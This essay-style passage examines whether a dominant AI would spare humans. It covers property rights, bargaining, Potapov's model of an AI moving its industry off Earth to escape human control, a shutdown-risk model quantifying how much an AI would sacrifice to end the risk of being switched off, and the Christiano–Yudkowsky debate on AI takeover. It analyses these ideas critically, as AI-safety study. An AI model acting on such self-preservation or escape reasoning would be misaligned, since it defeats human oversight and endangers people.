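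*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs to run. The paper argues that AI systems would support a legal system with such rights partly because it would protect them from each other. This is a better reason than fear of people, since it could still hold once people are too weak to threaten AI systems. But AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting people's. In the United States, settlers' property rights grew stronger and their courts and contracts kept working while the property rights of Native nations grew weaker.

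### Paying an AI to do no harm

Thompson considers an AI that doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, as a factory harms its neighbors by polluting a river. He borrows the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if the pollution costs the neighbors more than it would cost the factory to stop, they can pay the factory to stop and still be better off. The worse the harm, the more people would be willing to pay, so Thompson thinks they could pay the AI to avoid even large-scale harm if the two sides could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough.

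People cannot bribe an AI that wants nothing they have. If it does want something, such as land or metal, a dominant AI can usually take it. Coase's factory, by contrast, has to bargain for its neighbors' money because it cannot simply rob them.

People could still bargain with the AI by offering to hand over their property peacefully, but the offer would be worth only what the AI saved by not having to seize it. Suppose the property is worth 100 to the AI, which could seize it at a cost of 10, and people offer it in exchange for a promise to stop poisoning the air. The AI would gain by agreeing only if clean air cost it less than 10. With secure property rights, people could have paid up to 100.

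A few things are harder to take by force. People might know a password or where something is hidden, or they might be able to destroy an object before the AI reaches it. A rival AI might care whether they had consented to a deal. But most of these would protect people only once, because they lose their leverage when they hand over the password, for example. They would then depend on the AI to keep its promise, and the hardest of Thompson's conditions to meet is that somebody can enforce the terms.

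### Whether independence from Earth would help

If the AI could get what it wanted elsewhere, it might not need to take anything from people. Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that most discussions of conflict wrongly treat Earth as the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space has far more energy and material than Earth. Mars, for example, has carbon, water ice and many useful metals. An AI could cooperate with people while it still needed their factories, gradually build its own industry in space, and end up beyond human control without a war.

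Potapov builds on a model by D. Saklakov in which people may shut an AI down at any time, and the AI can end that risk through a confrontation that brings a one-time loss. Suppose the AI earns 1 in each period and has a discount factor of 0.99. With no risk of shutdown, its future is worth 100. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period, its future is worth about 50, so it would accept a loss of up to about 50 to end the risk. With a 0.1 percent chance, its future is worth about 91, and it would accept a loss of no more than about 9. An AI that moved its computers into space would lower this risk and so have less to gain by fighting.

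The argument is convincing for an AI whose main worry is that people will switch it off. The AI also has a good reason to avoid an early war, which would cut it off from the factories it needs to build rockets and robots. But moving into space would make a later attack less dangerous for the AI, since people could no longer easily strike back. Both the AI's gain from fighting and the harm it risks would shrink, and which falls faster depends on details the model leaves out.

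Timing is also a problem, because an AI could stop needing human workers on Earth long before it could build an industrial base on Mars. Potapov thinks such a base could take from several decades to a century, even with much better robots. Until then, Earth would be the best place to find metals, energy and finished machines. The AI might also worry that the people it left behind would build a rival. Potapov doesn't claim to have solved these problems. He says independence would remove some reasons for conflict, and that how the AI then treated people would depend on its values and on the institutions that people and the AI had built together.

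### Whether slight concern would be enough

A very wealthy AI would not have to value people highly to spare them. In the constructed example, a conqueror lets people with worthless labor live if he values their survival at more than 20. That is almost half of the 45 he gains by removing them, but only a billionth of the resources of an AI that has 20 billion.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made this argument in an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Christiano points out that people kill cows to get something they want, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker creatures that happened to exist. People might live long and happy lives if an AI cared even a trillionth as much about them as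 about everything else.

The physical quantities make this plausible, up to a point. A trillionth of the Sun's output is almost 20 times the power humanity now uses. But the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, more than 400 times as much as a trillionth. An AI that wanted to collect all the sunlight, and cared enough about people to give them only a trillionth of it, might keep them alive under artificial lamps while it let the planet go dark.

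Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, objects that needing few resources to spare people would not give an AI a reason to do so. He points out that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is as small a part of his fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. The AI would have to want people to survive, and Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from particular features of our evolution that AI will not share by default. Christiano's side can reply that many rich people do give money to strangers. Yudkowsky's comparison shows only that we cannot count on such generosity.

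Soares makes a different objection, that slight concern could take a form that does people little good. For example, an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting everyone's wishes, but only the most careful people might make wishes that left them alive and well. He expects most ways of caring a little about human preferences to turn out badly for the people who already exist.

Christiano thinks that if a misaligned AI took over, there would be about an even chance that most people would die. The AI might kill them during the fighting, have another goal that conflicts with their survival, dislike them, or find that keeping them alive takes more resources than expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also thinks that many people could die during the takeover or while the AI was expanding its industry, although he thinks keeping people alive would take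 few resources in the long run.

Timing supports this caution. Sparing people would take the smallest share of the AI's resources after it had spread far beyond Earth, but it would have to decide whether to spare them before then. Suppose people and the land they live on take up 10 percent of what the AI controls in the year it wins, and a billionth a century later. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources would keep people alive a century after winning, but it might not let them survive the first year. It could reduce the early share by moving them to a small area or waiting a little before it expanded. Whether it would do so depends on how much it disliked the delay, which we can't infer from the tiny share people would take up later.

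This dispute is about what an AI would value, so studying conquests cannot settle it. Conquests show that conquerors can care about people they do not need, but also that their concern can be highly selective, as when German policy toward workers depended on their race.

### Governments that no longer need their people

These incentives can arise without a hostile AI. *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, an online post, applies them to human governments whose machines can do the work of their citizens and soldiers. Such a government could switch farmland and factories from feeding and housing people to making weapons and exports, and it would lose no useful labor if the people died. The post concludes, too strongly, that every country would have to do this or be overrun by one that did. A reader replied that inertia alone makes such killing unlikely, and that a country with fewer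 drones could still deter an invader with nuclear weapons. Members of a government also have families, friends and supporters they want to keep alive, so they have much more than a trillionth's worth of concern for people. But neither nuclear weapons nor inertia would prevent slow neglect, and the rulers' concern might not extend far beyond their own group. A government could look after its supporters and let everyone else grow poorer. If those people protested, an automated army would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on them.
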